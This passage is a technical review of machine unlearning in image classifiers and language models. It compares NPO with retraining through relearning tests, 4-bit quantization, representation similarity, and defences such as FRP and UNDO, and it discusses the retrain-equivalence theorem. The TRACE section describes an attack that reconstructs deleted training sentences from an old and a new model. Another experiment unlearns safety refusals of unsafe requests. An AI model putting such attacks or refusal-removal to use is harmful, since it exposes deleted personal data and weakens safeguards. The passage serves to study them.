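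The last row shows Dolgova and Stich's own remedy. They train a small network, the local teacher, on the retained images most similar to the forget set, and use its predictions on the deleted images as targets. The teacher classified 47.9% of the deleted couches correctly, almost the same as the retrained model. A teacher trained on random retained images classified 0.3% correctly, presumably because those images included few couches. The procedure took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining and 2 for gradient ascent. It estimates the missing targets without thousands of extra models, though accuracy on new couches was still 6.6 points below the retrained model's. Dolgova and Stich did not test NPO. NPO's first step is a gradient-ascent step, so it may cause the same kind of damage, and its poor results on questions that mix forgotten and remembered authors are consistent with this.

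### From image classifiers to language models

Nobody appears to have published a direct version of Datamodel Matching for language models. The original paper warns that predicting a separate output for every class takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. A CIFAR-10 image needs ten predictions, while a 50-token answer from a model with a 128,000-token vocabulary would need 6.4 million, unless the developer predicted only the most likely tokens. EASE and DareU, described earlier, also estimate what the forget set contributed. But DareU only lowers a classifier's attribution score, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to prove to be true unlearning.

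*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested the matching step on language models by fine-tuning one model to match the true outputs of another that had never seen the forget set. The two models' outputs became almost identical on both the forget and retain sets. But when both models were then trained on the forget set, the matched model relearned it significantly faster. KLoM and the competition's $\varepsilon$ measure only outputs, so neither would have detected this difference.

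*Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* introduced a stricter version of U-LiRA, a per-example attack, for language models, and the attack could still detect unlearned texts with very high confidence.

Such tests are too expensive for text that a large model learned in pretraining. Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4. At that price, the 100 retrained models that KLoM uses would cost over $10 billion, and the competition's 512 would cost over $51 billion. The tests are feasible for fine-tuning benchmarks. Retraining Llama-2-7B for TOFU took 20 minutes in the comparison with DareU, so 100 retrained models would take about 33 hours. The TOFU studies of NPO described earlier did not compare it with many retrained models, although doing so would show how much of the gap between NPO and retraining exceeds the ordinary variation between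 seeds.

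## Tests of what remains inside the model

Two models can give the same answers but have different weights, and the difference may show only when someone changes those weights. The models are not equivalent if a little further training brings deleted text back in one but not the other. The formal definition of unlearning covers this case because it applies to every property of a model, including whether it can recite a song after 100 further training steps. Such differences matter in practice when other people can fine-tune or compress the model, as they can with any model whose weights are public.

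Quick relearning does not by itself show that a model kept the deleted data, because a model retrained without that data may also learn it quickly. A model retrained without some of TOFU's fictitious author profiles is still trained on the way the benchmark phrases its questions and answers, and one retrained without the Harry Potter novels is still trained on encyclopedia text about the characters. An experimenter therefore needs the control that Hu and colleagues used, a retrained model given the same further training.

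### Relearning after NPO

Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, used NPO to make a model forget the MUSE News articles and then trained it on a random sample of them. After more than 100 steps, the unlearning had been reversed. They did not run the same training on a model retrained without the articles, so some of this recovery may be ordinary learning from the sample.

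Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, did include a retrained model in their tests on TOFU. They measured extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the experimenter must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. If the experimenter must supply the first 15 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is $1 - 15/20 = 0.25$. The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the 10% task, with further training on the forget and retain sets together. RMU disturbs internal representations, and FRP, a pruning method by Chen and colleagues, sets selected weights to zero.

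| Further training | Retrained | NPO | RMU | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.085 | 0.035 | 0.062 |
| 1 epoch | 0.068 | 0.137 | 0.461 | 0.120 |
| 3 epochs | 0.097 | 0.255 | 0.792 | 0.203 |
| 5 epochs | 0.126 | 0.404 | 0.936 | 0.318 |
| 10 epochs | 0.365 | 0.820 | 0.999 | 0.752 |

RMU had the lowest score before the further training and the highest after it, so a test of its answers alone would have been badly misleading. The retrained model serves as the control. Over ten epochs on the same data, its score rose by 0.305 and NPO's rose by 0.735, so about two fifths of NPO's rise might have happened without any leftover information.

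Another of their tests avoids this problem by training only on the retain set, which contains nothing about the forgotten authors. The retrained model's score stayed at 0.06, while an NPO model's rose from 0.096 to 0.285. This training also repaired the NPO model's general ability to answer questions, which could raise the score a little. But the retrained model answers fluently and scores only 0.06, so fluency can't account for a score of 0.285, and the facts must have been in the NPO model's weights.

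How much comes back depends heavily on the NPO run. A second NPO model for the same task had better utility, and its score rose only from 0.085 to 0.097 after training on the retain set. When the further training included the forget set, the first model reached 0.396 after one epoch and the second only 0.137.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearned models recovered more from training on sentences with similar syntax than from training on sentences about the same topic. Unlearning may partly suppress a way of answering, which similar sentences then restore. This may also explain why NPO models relearned so much from TOFU's shortest answers in the SimNPO experiments.

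### The same outputs from different starting weights

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* provides the cleanest evidence that matching outputs is not enough. In the experiment mentioned earlier, a model matched to one that had never seen the forget set still relearned it faster than that model did. The matched model had 100 million parameters and had trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The model it imitated had trained only on the English, so the Korean was the material to forget.

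The researchers also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to match the same English-only model. It learned Korean at about the same speed as the model it imitated. Both imitators had the same target and reached nearly the same outputs, so the difference in speed must come from their starting weights. The researchers found the same result with arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the skills to forget.

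Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training data, far more than a request to delete a few documents would cover. Training is far more likely to build lasting internal structure for a language than for one person's biography. The experiment proves that output matching can fail in this way, but not that it will fail as badly for small deletions.

Ordinary forgetting also leaves traces. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), speech models that had switched from German to another language relearned German in 14.3% fewer steps than models trained on the new language. To check whether any earlier language would help, the researchers also compared them with a model that had switched from a third language. The advantage was still 12.8%, so most of it came from the earlier training in German.

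Such traces may fade if training goes on long enough. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on artificial languages with several levels of grammatical rules, then fine-tuned them on data that lacked some of the rules. The networks soon stopped using those rules, but the internal traces disappeared much later. While the traces remained, the networks relearned most levels of rules faster than a network starting from random weights, an advantage they mostly lost once the traces were gone. NPO runs usually last only a few epochs, which may be too short for the traces to disappear.

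### Rounding the weights

Developers often store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, a step called quantisation. In 2024 a different team from the one behind NPO, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can bring forgotten text back. These are their results on MUSE News:

| Model and precision | Verbatim, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set | PrivLeak |
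|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Original, 4-bit | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 | −99.8 |
| NPO with retain loss, full | 0.3 | 46.1 | 38.6 | 107.2 |
| NPO with retain loss, 4-bit | 33.2 | 51.4 | 48.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained, full | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained, 4-bit | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 | −2.2 |

When quantized to 4 bits, the NPO model is almost the same as the original model at 4 bits, while the retrained model changes little on the forget set. On the Harry Potter novels, going from full precision to 4 bits raised the NPO model's verbatim score from 0.4 to 66.0, while the retrained model's score went from 14.3 to 13.6. Across the methods that used a retain loss, the models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits.

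Recovery after rounding the weights is stronger evidence that the knowledge remained in the model than most relearning tests provide, because rounding adds no information about the forget set. Related knowledge can't explain the recovery either, since the retrained model has that knowledge and did not recover in the same way.

The cause is that unlearning barely moves the weights. The developers of unlearning methods use small learning rates to protect the rest of the model, typically 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama-3-8B. Rounding to $N$ bits puts every weight in a group on a grid with steps of

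$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

If the largest weight is 0.8, 4-bit quantization rounds weights to steps of 0.1. A weight that unlearning moved from 0.42 to 0.43 then rounds to 0.4, as the original would. At 8 bits the steps are 16 times finer, so the two values usually stay distinct, and the experiments found almost no recovery at that precision. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation. The explanation is incomplete, because rounding can also enlarge a change. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.44 to 0.46, the original rounds to 0.4 and the new value to 0.5, so some of the unlearning survives in a coarser form.

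The quantisation study by Zhang and colleagues also tested a remedy: using a larger learning rate but updating only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. When this was combined with NPO on the Harry Potter novels, the verbatim score stayed at zero after rounding. The model's knowledge score on the novels was 24.4, almost equal to the retrained model's 24.1 at the same precision, but on the encyclopedia whose content it should have retained, it scored 43.2 against 62.0. The researchers also found the method very sensitive to its settings.

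### Reconstructing deleted text from two models

A developer may keep the old model after a deletion, for audits or in case the new one fails. *TRACE* (October 2026) tested whether someone with both versions could reconstruct the deleted text with no prior knowledge of it. The attack looks for fluent text that is much less predictable to the new model than to the old one. To give approximate unlearning a fair chance, the study stopped each unlearning run when the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, was closest to a retrained model's on both deleted and retained text.

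The most useful comparison used news sentences from MUSE and TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, with eight sentences deleted at a time.

| How the developer deleted the sentences | Sentences reconstructed exactly |
|---|---|
| NPO, attacker has the weights | 51.25% |
| NPO, attacker has only output probabilities | 27.5% |
| Retraining without the sentences | 5% |

If the researchers used ten batches of eight sentences here, as they did in their main experiments, these are 41, 22 and 4 sentences out of 80. NPO leaked much more than retraining, but retraining leaked too. Retraining removes the sentences' influence only from the new model, so the difference between the old and new models indicates which text the developer removed.

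Exact unlearning satisfies the formal definition but still exposes deleted data to someone who has both the old and new models, because the definition only covers an observer who receives one model. To prevent this, a developer has to delete the old model or restrict access to it, whichever method produced the new one.

Part of the gap between NPO and retraining may come from how the attack works. The attack with access to the weights searches only tokens whose internal codes changed. Plain NPO changes few of these codes, while retraining probably changes many, which would make the search harder after retraining. The attack that used only output probabilities could not narrow its search this way, yet it still recovered over five times as many sentences after NPO as the attack on the retrained model did.

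The leak grew when the model had memorised more of the data. When the researchers trained the original TinyLlama for six epochs instead of four, exact reconstruction after NPO rose from 51.25% to 83.75% with access to the weights, and from 27.5% to 57.5% without it. On Llama-2-7B it reached 95%. They did not repeat the retraining comparison in these settings, so it is unknown how much more a retrained model would have leaked. Adding noise during unlearning made reconstruction harder but weakened the unlearning.

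### Comparing internal representations

Researchers can also examine how a model represents an input before it produces an answer. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, studied image classifiers that had to forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. They also trained ten models without that class, which showed how much such models normally vary. Their main measure, CKA, compares which images two models treat as similar, and is 1 when the patterns match perfectly.

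They then trained the models on five images from the deleted class and counted the epochs until accuracy on new images of that class reached 90%.

| | Accuracy on deleted class | Similarity to retrained models on deleted class | Epochs to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.58 | – |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.80 | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) |
| SSD | 0% | 0.60 | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) |
| POUR-D | 0% | 0.63 | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
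| SCRUB | 0% | 0.52 | 4–5 (3 of 3 runs) |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.09 | never (0 of 3 runs) |

Every method looks perfect when judged by accuracy, but the unlearned models' similarity to a retrained model is well outside the range of 0.78 to 0.84 found between pairs of retrained models. SCRUB and Amnesiac made the model less similar to a retrained one than it was before unlearning. On images the models should have kept, SCRUB and SSD shifted the average representation in directions about 106 and 110 degrees away from the shift that retraining produces. For another retrained model, the angle was about 57 degrees.

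A different representation doesn't prove that a model kept the data, because a network can organise its inputs in several ways and still produce the same outputs. The relearning results are therefore needed to interpret the mismatch. SSD and POUR-D both relearned the deleted class sooner than the retrained models while doing better on the other classes, which is good evidence of under-unlearning. SCRUB's result means little, because the model had lost all accuracy on the other classes by the time it recovered the deleted one. Amnesiac differed from retraining in the other direction, as it was harder to restore than a retrained model.

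Similarity to the retrained models also did not predict relearning speed. POUR-D was slightly more similar to them than SSD but relearned in about half the time. Yong and colleagues did not test NPO, and they deleted a whole class rather than scattered examples.

### Distance from the original weights

If unlearning is easy to reverse because the weights barely move, moving them further might make it more lasting. Chen and colleagues tested this on 30 unlearned TOFU models that still worked properly. They computed the rank correlation between how far each model had moved from the original weights and how much it regained in relearning. A correlation of −1 would mean that models that moved further always regained less. The result was −0.36, or −0.10 without the models unlearned with FRP, their own method.

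Which weights move appears to matter more. Chen and colleagues give each weight a score $\mathcal{F}$ for its importance to the forget set and a score $\mathcal{R}$ for its importance to the retain set, based on its size and how active its input is on each. With $D$ for the squared changes made by unlearning, their predictor is

$$\cos(\mathcal{F}, D) - \cos(\mathcal{R}, D)$$

It is high when the changes fall mainly on weights that matter to the forget set. Its correlation with recovery was −0.78, or −0.74 without FRP. The reasoning is that training changes a weight in proportion to its input, so a weight whose input is near zero on the retain set will barely change when someone trains the model on that set. The argument is weaker when the further training includes the forget set, which makes those inputs active again.

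Moving a model's weights far from the original can also move them away from the retrained weights. On the 10% task with the smaller Llama model, the retrained weights were 3.3 units from the original, the NPO weights 1.1 and the FRP weights 111. NPO therefore ended at most 4.4 units from the retrained model, while FRP ended at least 108 away. FRP's changes are hard to undo, but they are very different from the changes retraining makes.

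### How far defences narrow the gap

FRP's advantage over NPO depends on the comparison. After ten epochs of relearning, FRP closed about 15% of the gap between NPO and the retrained model. It also cut utility to 0.41 before relearning, compared with 0.57 for NPO and 0.59 for the retrained model. Against the weaker NPO model, which reached 0.396 after one epoch, FRP closed over 80% of the gap. SHRED, the fixed-target method discussed earlier, also regained less than NPO but more than a retrained model.

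Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, look for the weakness in the model's representations. These vary much more in a few directions than in all the others, and unlearning mostly changes those few. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance in direction $k$, their simplified analysis predicts that relearning for $T$ steps reverses a share of about

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

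where $c$ is a constant. By the time relearning has reversed 95% of the change in one direction, it has reversed only 3% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Their defence therefore concentrates unlearning on the low-variance directions.

One test of the new defence used multiple-choice questions about computer security. After unlearning, the model was trained further on some questions and tested on others chosen to share little information with them. With one existing method, accuracy rose from 27% to 56%, almost its level before unlearning. With an earlier defence it reached 37%, and with the new one added it reached 32%. Using separate test questions makes it less likely that the further training taught the answers. Without a retrained model for comparison, it is unclear how much of the remaining rise would also occur in a model that had never learned the material.

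Other defences make forgetting last by training the model towards something that retraining would not produce. *Unlearning That Lasts* introduces JensUn, which trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea". It limits the size of the early updates, so the model can train for longer without damage. The models recovered little of the forgotten knowledge after further training on other topics, and little or nothing on held-out questions after training on part of the forget set or rounding the weights to 4 bits. Again, there was no retrained model to compare with. Yan and colleagues train the model to withstand small harmful changes to its weights and representations, and report more resistance to relearning than with earlier methods.

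The defence that came closest to a retrained model's resistance is UNDO, from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. It starts with an unlearned model, damages all its weights and then trains the damaged copy to imitate the undamaged one. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. Larger values of $\alpha$ made relearning slower and the repair longer. At the strongest setting, the models resisted relearning as well as ones retrained without the unwanted data, for 60% to 80% of the computation. The researchers did not use NPO for the first step. On a larger pretrained model, with much less repair training, UNDO cost almost five percentage points on MMLU and was no longer clearly better than other defences.

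## Experiments and proofs about the order of training

NPO requires the finished model and the forget set, but no record of the order of the training data. Developers train most language models in stages, such as web text, then instructions, then mathematics, and changing the order changes the final weights. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that methods like NPO therefore can't reliably reproduce a retrained model.

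The argument concerns *local unlearning*, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set. Gradient ascent and plain NPO are local, but NPO with a retain loss, which produced most of the better results described earlier, is not, because it also uses gradients computed on retained data.

The property they think is out of reach is *retrain equivalence*. An unlearned model $\theta_u$ has it if its predictions on test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are, on average, close to those of the retrained model $\theta_r$:

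$$d(\theta_u, \theta_r) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert f(\theta_u, x_i) - f(\theta_r, x_i)\rVert^2 \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the largest difference the developer will accept.

### The theorem

Yu and colleagues prove their result for linear regression. One model trains on dataset A and then on dataset B, while another trains on B and then on A. Each stage minimises the squared error on its own data plus a penalty for moving away from the previous stage's weights:

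$$\lVert X\theta - y\rVert^2 + \mu \lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{previous}}\rVert^2$$

The order of training matters even in a model with a single weight. Suppose the weight starts at 0, the one example in A fits best with a weight of 1, and the one in B fits best with a weight of 0. If both inputs equal 1 and $\mu = 1$, each stage moves the weight halfway to its best value for that stage's example. Training on A and then B moves the weight to 0.5 and then to 0.25. Training on B first leaves the weight at 0, and training on A then moves it to 0.5.

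Both models then unlearn the same $k$ examples, with inputs $u_1, \dots, u_k$ and labels $v_1, \dots, v_k$, by gradient ascent with step size $\eta$:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{2\eta}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(u_i^\top\theta_{t-1} - v_i\right)u_i$$

Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels the labels. If $\Delta_t$ is the difference between the two models' weights after $t$ steps, then

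$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i u_i^\top\right)\Delta_{t-1}$$

The matrix in brackets stretches the part of the difference that lies in the directions of the forget-set inputs, and it leaves the part perpendicular to all of them unchanged. Repeated stretching gives exponential growth. Yu and colleagues show that, when the data come from continuous distributions, the two models almost certainly differ in the forget set's directions from the start, and that a large enough test set will detect this. After some number of steps $t_0$, the distance between the models' predictions satisfies

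$$d \ge c\,(1+\rho)^{2t}$$

where $c$ is positive and $\rho$ is an average of the growth rates in the different directions.

In one dimension, suppose two models' weights differ by 0.01 and each step multiplies the difference by 1.1. The difference is 0.026 after 10 steps, 0.067 after 20 and 1.17 after 50. If the forget input is 1, the models' predictions on it differ by the same amounts. From step 32 on, the predictions differ by more than 0.2, so no single retrained model's prediction can be within 0.1 of both.

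### What the theorem leaves open

In this example, gradient ascent also multiplies each model's own error on the forgotten example by 1.1 per step. Suppose the two models start with errors of 0.05 and 0.06, and the retrained model's error is 0.10. After six steps the errors are 0.089 and 0.106, both close to the retrained model's. After 50 steps they are 5.9 and 7.0, and both models are useless. The theorem guarantees a large gap only late in training, so it doesn't rule out that stopping early gives a good match from either order.

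With more than one weight, early stopping may not be enough, because the part of the difference between the two models that is perpendicular to the forget-set inputs never changes. This also holds when NPO's adaptive weighting is applied to a linear model with plain gradient descent, since every update is still a combination of the forget-set inputs. If the perpendicular part is large enough to affect test results, no stopping time will bring both models close to the same target. This seems a better argument against local methods than the exponential growth, because it applies from the first step, although the perpendicular part could be small.

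The subtraction in the proof works for any two starting models, including two trained in the same order with different random seeds. The proof therefore shows that gradient ascent magnifies differences between starting models, whether they come from the order of training or another source.

The growth is exponential because the gradient of a squared error increases with the error. Language models use log-probabilities, whose gradient with respect to a token's logit is never larger than 1 in size. For a one-token answer with only two options, gradient ascent lowers the logit $z$ of the forgotten option at a rate of $1-p$, in suitable units of time, where $p$ is that option's probability. The quantity $z + e^z$ then falls by 1 per unit of time. Two models that start with logits of 4.0 and 3.9, or probabilities of 98.2% and 98.0%, end up with logits 5.3 apart, so the gap grows about fiftyfold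 before leveling off. NPO starts with the same gradient, but its adaptive weight changes the later updates, and the theorem doesn't cover NPO.

### Moving the forget set through training

To test whether order matters in language models, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets in turn. Three always came in the same order: 4,000 general instructions, TOFU's 4,000 questions and answers, and 8,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The fourth contained 4,500 refusals of unsafe requests, each beginning with a version of "Sorry, I can not assist you". The researchers placed the refusals first, second, third or last, then made each model unlearn them with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO. One pass through the refusals took about 35 updates.

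They measured forgetting by how far the average log-probability fell for the standard opening and 20 rephrasings of it. These are the scores for NPO:

| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.934 | 0.660 | 1.215 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.184 | 2.212 | 3.445 | 0.683 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.616 | 0.148 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.761 | 3.997 | 3.066 | 0.644 |
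| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.117 | 1.021 | 2.313 | −0.855 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, a score of 3.445 means a typical refusal became about 31 times less likely, while 0.683 means it became half as likely. The negative score means refusals became more likely. Unlearning may have moved probability from the standard opening to its rephrasings, which the score also counts.

The effect on mathematics varied too. After NPO, the change in accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 13 to 37 percentage points on Llama-2-13B and from −24 to 4 on Qwen2.5-14B, depending on where the refusals had been. It is unclear whether positive values are losses or gains, because the paper describes the changes as degradation in its text but marks higher values as better in its table. If higher is better, every Llama-2-13B model improved at mathematics. Under either reading, the spread is over 20 points for each model.

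The training order could also change which method looked better. On the smallest Llama model, NPO forgot more than SimNPO when the refusals came first (1.934 versus 1.050) and less when they came second (0.660 versus 1.471). In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, a companion web page from Princeton Language and Intelligence, the researchers call it unfair to compare methods without considering the training order.

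Some of the variation may be only a difference in speed. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average log-probability of TOFU answers, which the model should have kept, changed by 0.55, 0.55 and 0.78 when the refusals came first, second and third. Each change is roughly a quarter of the forget score, so the three models may have changed in much the same way at different speeds. A developer could correct for that by training until the forget score reached a chosen level. But this doesn't work for Llama-3.2-1B, because the order also affected the side effects of forgetting. With the refusals last, the TOFU average changed by 0.26 for a forget score of only 0.05, while with the refusals first it changed by 0.43 for a score of 1.93.

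Random variation can't fully explain the effect of order. Yu and colleagues repeated the Qwen2.5-1.5B experiment with four seeds, and the results for each position agreed closely across seeds in the first few steps. They then diverged, as one would expect if unlearning magnifies small differences of any kind. The effect also persisted with other learning rates and a different schedule for lowering the rate.

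The experiments are a weaker test of NPO and SimNPO than they appear. On Llama-2-13B, the forget scores for NPO and gradient ascent never differed by more than 0.006, so NPO's adaptive weight probably stayed close to its starting value of 1. The paper also prints the SimNPO loss without the division by answer length. If the experiments used that formula, they tested NPO without its reference model rather than the method Fan and colleagues proposed.

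### Why recent data was slower to forget

Forgetting was slowest when models learned the refusals last, which Yu and colleagues call the *recency effect*. They count one exception among the 15 combinations of model and method, SimNPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their table has another, SimNPO on Qwen2.5-14B, where the model that learned the refusals last forgot more than those that learned them first or second. The effect held in the other 13 cases, including all five with NPO.

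Later training stages weaken what a model learned earlier, so a model is probably most confident in the refusals when it has just learned them. Gradient ascent changes confident predictions very slowly. In the two-option example, lowering a probability to 50% takes about 52 units of time from 98%, but only about 8 from 88%. Yu and colleagues also suspect that the model fits its last dataset unusually well because the learning rate falls toward the end of training.

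Initial confidence can't be the whole explanation, since some Llama models with nearly identical predictions before unlearning still diverged. Slow forgetting also doesn't always protect other abilities. When the researchers raised the learning rate on Qwen2.5-1.5B to 0.00005, the model that had learned the refusals last was still the slowest to forget them, but it had the worst damage to what it should have kept.

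The recency effect concerns the order of fine-tuning stages and doesn't seem to extend to pretraining. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compares the unlearning of real faces and landmarks, which an image-and-text model had learned in pretraining, with that of invented ones it had learned in fine-tuning. The fine-tuned knowledge collapsed much faster. The paper suggests that invented facts are more isolated from the rest of the model's knowledge. Earlier studies cited in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) likewise found that behaviours from pretraining are harder to remove by later training than the reverse.

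Recent data was also easier to unlearn in *Form and Function* (2026), which measures how close the system comes to the state it would have reached without the data, including the optimiser's stored information about recent updates. The influence of a deleted example spreads through that stored information as training continues, so older examples need a stronger correction. Yu and colleagues instead measure how fast the probability of the forgotten text falls. The two findings are compatible because a recent example could lose probability slowly and still need only a small correction to match retraining.

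Unlearning can depend on how a model learned a fact as well as when. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) kept the facts the same and varied the text that taught them. The variety of paraphrases and the structure of the data both significantly affected how well the models could unlearn the facts.

### Whether paraphrases become less likely too

The order of training also affected whether forgetting one wording made another less likely. Yu and colleagues wrote 40 unsafe requests, each with a refusal and two compliant answers in different words. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on the three sets of answers one after another, in each of the six possible orders. They then ran gradient ascent for 20 epochs on one of the compliant wordings and tracked all three answers.

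In four of the orders, only the targeted wording became unlikely. In the other two, both compliant wordings became less likely than the refusal. The model had learned the targeted wording first in both, which may help explain the result. It may also be a coincidence, because 9 of the 15 possible pairs of orders have one set of answers in the same position.

Yu and colleagues use the term *superficial forgetting* for cases where only the targeted wording becomes unlikely, and they consider it often undesirable. Their view is reasonable if the aim is to stop the model from complying with unsafe requests. For data deletion, though, superficial forgetting is probably the better result. The other compliant wording belongs to the retain set, so a retrained model would have trained on it and would still be likely to produce it. Making both wordings unlikely would then be over-unlearning.

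### One retrained model or several

The impossibility argument assumes that models trained in different orders should all match the same retrained model, which isn't always true. If the forget set is only part of dataset A, retraining without it still uses the rest of A and all of B, and the two orders still produce different models. The formal definition of unlearning, as stated by Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), holds the training procedure fixed. Each unlearned model therefore has its own target, and two models could behave differently and both be correct.

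The targets are the same when the forget set is an entire stage and the other stages keep their order. In the main language-model experiment, removing the refusals always leaves instructions, TOFU and mathematics, in that order. All four versions of each model therefore share one target, apart from random variation, and widely different results can't all match it. The objection is more damaging to the theorem, which doesn't require the forget set to be part of the training data.

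In the paraphrase experiment, removing the targeted wording leaves two possible orders for the remaining answers, so three of the six models share one target and three share the other. In each group, one model lost both compliant wordings and two lost only the targeted one, so different targets alone can't explain the different outcomes.

The experiments show that some of the models must have missed their target, but not which ones or by how much, because Yu and colleagues didn't measure a retrained model. They say they weren't trying to find the order that ends closest to retraining. But adding a retrained model to the main experiment would have taken only one more training run per base model, without the refusals. On the smallest models, all four stages together took about two hours on four GPUs.

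The choice of forget set also limits what the results imply for privacy requests. The model learns a general behaviour from the nearly identical openings of the 4,500 refusals, whereas a request to delete someone's data would usually involve a few documents with specific facts. The order of training may matter less, or differently, for such documents.

### What a retain loss changes

Yu and colleagues argue that when a model has trained in stages, an unlearning method can achieve at most two of three goals: working without knowledge of the training history, matching retraining, and using only forget-set gradients. This *impossibility triangle* is a broader claim than their theorem, which covers gradient ascent in linear regression. A general proof would have to rule out every local method, including one that inferred something about the training order from the model's weights.

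A developer who adds a retain loss no longer uses only gradients from the forget set. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) analyses this approach for linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The developer minimises the retain loss minus $\rho$ times the forget loss. If $\rho$ is small enough, this objective has only one minimum, so training reaches the same model from any starting point and the order of training no longer matters.

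The minimum is still in the wrong place. For a single forgotten example, let $e$ be the retrained model's error on it, and let $k$ be its *leverage*, which is high when the retained data does little to determine the prediction. The unlearned model's prediction then differs from the retrained model's by

$$\frac{\rho k}{1-\rho k}\,e$$

With $k = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the error on the forgotten example is a third larger than the retrained model's. With $\rho = 1$, it is twice as large. Zhao and colleagues approximate NPO near the retrained model by multiplying $\rho$ by the adaptive weight. A smaller weight reduces the gap but doesn't close it. In general, the gap disappears only if the retrained model already predicts the forgotten example perfectly or if $\rho$ is zero, which means training on the retain set alone.

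The analysis also assumes the retrained model is the one that best fits the whole retain set at once. If the original training had stages, retraining would too, and the result could depend on their order. A retain loss that mixes data from all the stages would pull every model toward the same solution, even if their order should lead to different retrained models.

Neural networks can have many minima, so the starting point can matter again. Zhao and colleagues checked their formulas on image classifiers by starting from the retrained model and making small changes. The predicted gaps on the forget set correlated with the actual gaps at 0.89 to 0.98. Starting from the original model, as a developer would, could lead to a different solution, where the predictions failed.

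In another test, they made a small network forget one class of handwritten digits. SimNPO's outputs on the forgotten images differed from the retrained model's by 0.009 on average, compared with 0.032 for NPO. SimNPO came closer because its weights had shrunk to about 0.0001, which left almost nothing but the retain loss. When the researchers swapped the two methods' values of $\beta$, the results swapped too. The comparison was easier than usual because their retrained model was the original one trained further on the retain set, rather than one trained from scratch.

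Training on retained data doesn't always lead to the retrained solution either. Dolgova and colleagues also used their toy dataset, which has an easy shortcut and a harder clue, to analyse a method that gives the forget set random labels while training on the retain set. If the forget set is 5% of the data, the shortcut ends up 9.5 times as strong as the harder clue, however long training lasts. In the retrained model, the shortcut becomes negligible compared with the harder clue.

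Yu and colleagues object that methods using the retain set struggle to scale, because they tend to need more retained data as that data gets more complex. Some simple models avoid this problem. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier whose fit depends on the data only through stored sums, so subtracting the deleted examples' terms gives the same fit as retraining without them.

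### Using the training history

Another way out of the triangle is to use the training history. Developers often save checkpoints, copies of the model from earlier in training, but having these doesn't automatically help NPO. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) tested NPO and other standard methods on earlier versions of a Llama-3.2-1B model, then added a scaled copy of the resulting weight changes to the final model. On TOFU's 10% task, this usually worked worse than unlearning the final model directly. The earlier versions were the pretrained and instruction-tuned models, which had never seen TOFU's invented authors, so they had no knowledge of those authors to remove. The paper's own method for using checkpoints did better.

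*Form and Function* replays a window of recent training to rebuild both the weights and the optimiser's state. On a logistic classifier, this gave the smallest later error of any method that wasn't given the right answer in advance. Correcting the optimiser's state alone was not enough, because the deleted data had already influenced later updates. Replay requires a record of the training run, which many developers of large models don't have.

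Yu and colleagues suggest reconsidering the goal of unlearning when neither the training history nor the retain set is available. They favour practical measures of unlearning's effects over a single comparison with retraining. Yoon and colleagues object to this kind of change because an easier goal makes it unclear what the developer is guaranteeing.

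## Provable guarantees of closeness to retraining

For some models, researchers have proved that an approximate method satisfies the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition, and they call such methods *certified*. The proofs usually bound how far the unlearned model can be from the retrained one, and the methods add enough random noise to hide a difference of that size. NPO has no such bound and adds no such noise.

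### A Newton step, then noise

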